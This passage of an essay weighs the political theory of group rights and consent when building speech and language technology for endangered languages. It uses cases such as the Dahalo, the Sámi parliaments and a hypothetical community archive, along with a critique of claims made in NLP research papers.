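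Asking whether the elders would accept an app that only members could open can separate the two effects. If they would, they mainly want protection from outsiders, and Kymlicka's theory supports them. If not, they are also restricting members, though only mildly, because access to a particular set of tapes is hardly a basic liberty. Forbidding younger members to record themselves or to teach their own children would be much more serious.

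Kymlicka makes an exception for Indigenous peoples and other groups whose lands a state has conquered. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that outsiders should not force liberal principles on them. On this view, the government would have no right to overrule the elders even if they were treating younger members unfairly.

The American philosopher Susan Moller Okin found the grounds for this exception unconvincing. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, Okin (1998) also argued that Kymlicka paid too little attention to the home, where families can control women without any formal rule. She held that a girl's self-respect depends at least as much on her place within her culture as on whether the culture survives. She cited Laurie Olsen's study of immigrant students in a California high school, where the young men tended to feel they could choose between two cultures, while families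 expected the young women to keep up the old one and pass it on to their children.

If the people in the example expect mothers to pass on the language, young women in the cities have that duty but lack the recordings that would help them fulfil it. Okin recommended that young women participate fully in negotiations over group rights, because older women often help to enforce the existing order. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she called for independent discussions with young women but noted that they often disagree with each other. Consulting them would therefore make the decision fairer, but would not guarantee a decision in favour of the app.

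Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objected that setting younger women against older ones is a little like "divide and rule". This is a practical danger in language technology, where a company that wanted the recordings could find ten enthusiastic students in a city, call them the community and announce that it had permission. Okin's recommendation is sound if the people bring their own younger members into the decision, but a company should not choose which members it listens to.

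Her more drastic suggestion was that women in a very patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed. This is harder to apply to a closed archive, which does far less harm than her examples of forced marriage and genital cutting. She also counted a language's need for protection as a point against the suggestion.

Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that elites usually dominate their groups and that families bully daughters into marriages. But he doubts that a stronger authority would fix this, since elites are also well placed to capture the state. He points to the Australian officials who, mostly with good intentions, took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and put them in white foster homes.

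Kukathas would give groups no special rights. Their leaders have authority only while members accept it, and anyone may leave. In the example, nobody could force the elders to open their archive, and the elders could not stop younger members from leaving to make their own app.

The freedom to leave a language community protects people best when they can rebuild what they leave behind, as a breakaway congregation can by meeting in another hall. Even people who already live in a city, for whom leaving looks easy, cannot take the community's recordings of their grandmothers with them, and they cannot make new ones once the speakers have died.

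This theory also protects the elders less than it seems to. Kukathas allows no exemptions from the law on cultural grounds and no subsidies for dying languages. If a university legally owned the tapes, as universities often do, the elders would have no special right to stop it from licensing them to the company. Few small languages would get a speech recogniser, because most depend on public money or charity for one.

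On all three views, younger members may record their own speech and build an app from it. The elders could help by keeping the ceremonies closed, letting families decide about recordings of their own relatives, and recording some new lessons for the app. But they might refuse, which would hurt learners who have no other fluent speaker to listen to. So closing an archive is not a neutral choice, even though the elders can reopen it later and could not recall an app that thousands of people had downloaded.

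### Members who prefer another language

Some members want neither an archive nor an app. In 1991 the phonetician Peter Ladefoged asked a speaker of Dahalo, the language of a few hundred people in rural Kenya, whether his sons spoke it. According to the Foundation for Endangered Languages, the man proudly said that they spoke only Swahili, which he saw as part of Kenya's future.

*Another view of endangered languages* (Ladefoged, 1992) replied to a group of linguists who had called for efforts to save such languages. Ladefoged praised their work but held that people could reasonably disagree about preservation. Tanzania, for example, was using Swahili to build national unity and regarded tribalism as a threat. Ladefoged declined to question this judgement, and he thought it would be irresponsible for a linguist to do anything there that seemed to help preserve tribalism.

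These arguments are separate and can conflict. Respect for the father's choice would also protect a neighbour who wanted to raise her children in Dahalo, but a government that wanted everyone to speak Swahili might make that harder for her. Kymlicka's account of states that push minorities into a common language is about Western democracies, but it fits this case too. If the schools and jobs are all in Swahili, the father's pride may partly result from government policy, though it can still be his own considered view.

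In a 1993 reply to Ladefoged, the linguist Nancy Dorian argued that a linguist who stands aside is also taking a political position, and that descendants may regret the loss of a language their parents were content to give up. Another reply, from the Foundation for Endangered Languages, addresses whether "comfortable professionals" are presumptuous to intervene, and objects to the "gross analysis" behind that question. It also reports that Irish is losing ground in its rural heartland but growing in cities, where people have deliberately created communities of speakers, such as a school in Belfast. The last rural speakers of a language may therefore not be the only people with an interest in it.

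Ladefoged also has supporters. In *Language Endangerment*, the linguist Salikoko Mufwene credits him with asking what speakers themselves gain and lose by changing language, a question most of the literature had neglected. *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (Davis, 2026), an essay by a computer scientist who says he is no expert on the subject, quotes a warning that languages can preserve gender hierarchies and caste distinctions, for instance in their pronouns and honorifics. A woman whose first language obliges her to address others as her superiors may therefore have something to gain by changing to another.

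Davis thinks preservation almost never succeeds unless the community wants it, but he allows that the wish may come from only "some part of it, or individuals". Bird accepts that Indigenous people may abandon their languages, but "people" here could mean each person or the people as a whole. The difference matters because many separate choices can produce a result that few of the choosers wanted. Every parent in a village might hope the language survives and still raise their own children in Swahili, trusting the neighbours to pass it on.

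Some governments deal with this by limiting parents' choices. Quebec's restrictions on English, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of a group right that limits the freedom of non-members, also limit members. The law keeps most French-speaking parents from sending their children to publicly funded English schools, and in 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a challenge from some of these parents. A rule like this can be fair if most parents want the language to survive and would follow the rule if others did. It would be much harder to justify to the Dahalo father, who did not want his sons to speak Dahalo.

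The Dahalo father was entitled to raise his sons in Swahili, but he could speak only for his own household. A builder should take his answer as a reason to leave him alone, not to turn away another Dahalo speaker who asks for help. If some speakers are willing to make recordings, his grandchildren will have a choice about learning Dahalo that his sons did not have. Ladefoged's practice was consistent with this, since he recorded many endangered languages.

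### Consent, representation and refusal

For a builder who wants permission, Cooper and colleagues recommend working through a community's representative bodies as well as through personal relationships. Such a body can bargain with a university or company on more equal terms than one person can, and the community's members already know it. This is good advice, especially for researchers who would otherwise consult only their friends.

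However, most of these bodies exist for other purposes. For his work in Arnhem Land, Bird had a research permit from the Northern Land Council, which represents Aboriginal landowners across a large region. He also had approvals from the board of Warddeken Land Management, which runs the local ranger programme, and from his university's ethics committee. This is a careful set of permissions, but Kunwinjku speakers did not choose any of these bodies to make decisions about their language.

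Where language bodies do exist, they may disagree. The Quechua academy in Cusco, Peru, writes the language with five vowels, while the state's official alphabet has three. A company that makes a Quechua spellchecker has to side with one of them.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets a standard of free, prior and informed consent. People must be able to decide without pressure, before the work begins, and with a proper understanding of what it involves. The last condition is especially difficult to meet for old recordings. An elder who agreed to let a linguist tape her in 1985 could not have known that software would one day imitate her voice.

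The Declaration treats consent as a decision that a people makes through its own institutions, and does not specify how many members may dissent. Article 22 calls for particular attention to the rights and needs of elders, women and youth, among others. In the example, those groups include both sides of the dispute. The standard also applies only to Indigenous peoples, so it does not cover speakers of Swiss German or Nigerian Pidgin.

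Builders can instead ask each speaker for consent. This prevents a council from volunteering someone's voice without her permission, but her consent is not enough when she tells a story that belongs to her whole clan. Individual consent also gives no say to people who are never recorded. If fifty speakers agree, a company may be able to build a system that speaks the language of 5,000 people. The others have little reason to object if the system transcribes shopping lists, but a strong reason if it composes ceremonial speeches.

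A refusal is the clearest answer a builder can get, but it applies only to what the people refusing have a claim to. Te Hiku Media could withhold its own recordings but could not keep the Māori language out of Whisper. The elders in the example can likewise withhold their tapes, but they cannot refuse on behalf of the whole language community.

Deciding who may speak for a language community is harder when its speakers live in several states. People speak North Sámi in Norway, Sweden and Finland, and each country has its own elected Sámi Parliament. The three parliaments cooperate, but none can give consent for the other two. They also have to decide who belongs on their electoral rolls. In Finland, the highest administrative court added people to the roll against the Sámi Parliament's wishes, and in 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee found that this had violated Sámi rights.

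The Sámi are unusually well organised, but no single body represents the millions of Quechua speakers in Peru, Bolivia, Ecuador and neighbouring countries. Requiring a company to get consent from every Quechua organisation would let any one of them block a tool that millions of people wanted, while requiring consent from only one would let the company keep asking until one agreed.

It seems fairest to let each body decide about its own recordings and its own members' participation. A Bolivian organisation could keep its archive out of a machine translator but could not stop Peruvians from contributing to one. Some Bolivians would see a product they had opposed go on sale in their language, which is a real harm, though a smaller one than losing control of their own recordings.

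### Researchers who claim to serve a community

Researchers often say whom their work will help without giving a source for the claim. Ousidhoum and colleagues found unsupported claims of decolonisation or rescue in 11% of the 100 papers they reviewed, and 14% offered technology as a solution to social or political problems without showing how it would work. Serving communities was a stated goal in 55%. The papers mostly supported their claims by citing other NLP papers, which the researchers counted 76 times, compared with only nine cases in which a paper relied on a poll or a scientific article.

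Ousidhoum and colleagues also matched ten papers on multilingual work or less-resourced languages with ten on English or Chinese that tackled the same tasks. The technical contributions were comparable, but the first group more often promised benefits such as disaster relief or calmer ethnic relations. The researchers suggest reviewers may be partly responsible, because they expect more justification for work on languages other than English.

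The percentages are rough, because the researchers picked the papers by hand, two of the three did all the labelling, and none of them asked the papers' authors what they meant. The researchers also judged that 85% of the papers set out a clear path from the technical work to its goal.

Ousidhoum and colleagues write that belonging to a community does not make an author representative of all its speakers, because people who share a language differ in income, schooling, age, location and access to technology. This point does not depend on the percentages. Surveys have found that speakers differ even over spellcheckers. In the example, a granddaughter with a computer science degree cannot speak for the settlement, and an elder who has never lived in a city cannot speak for her.

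Adding more authors to a paper may not help much. In 2025, the main archive of NLP research added 135 papers with more than 15 authors, many more than in 2020. Ousidhoum and colleagues report that people whose first publication was such a paper hardly ever published in the archive again, and they doubt that these projects lead to lasting involvement. Some of these people have had little time to publish again, so this finding may exaggerate the problem.

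Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by claiming to speak for fewer people. Zhao and colleagues could report what 22 teachers at two schools wanted without presenting it as what Hawaiians want. The granddaughter could tell a developer that she and forty of her cousins want an app and will record their own voices for it. That is reason enough to build one, and she doesn't have to claim that the elders agree.
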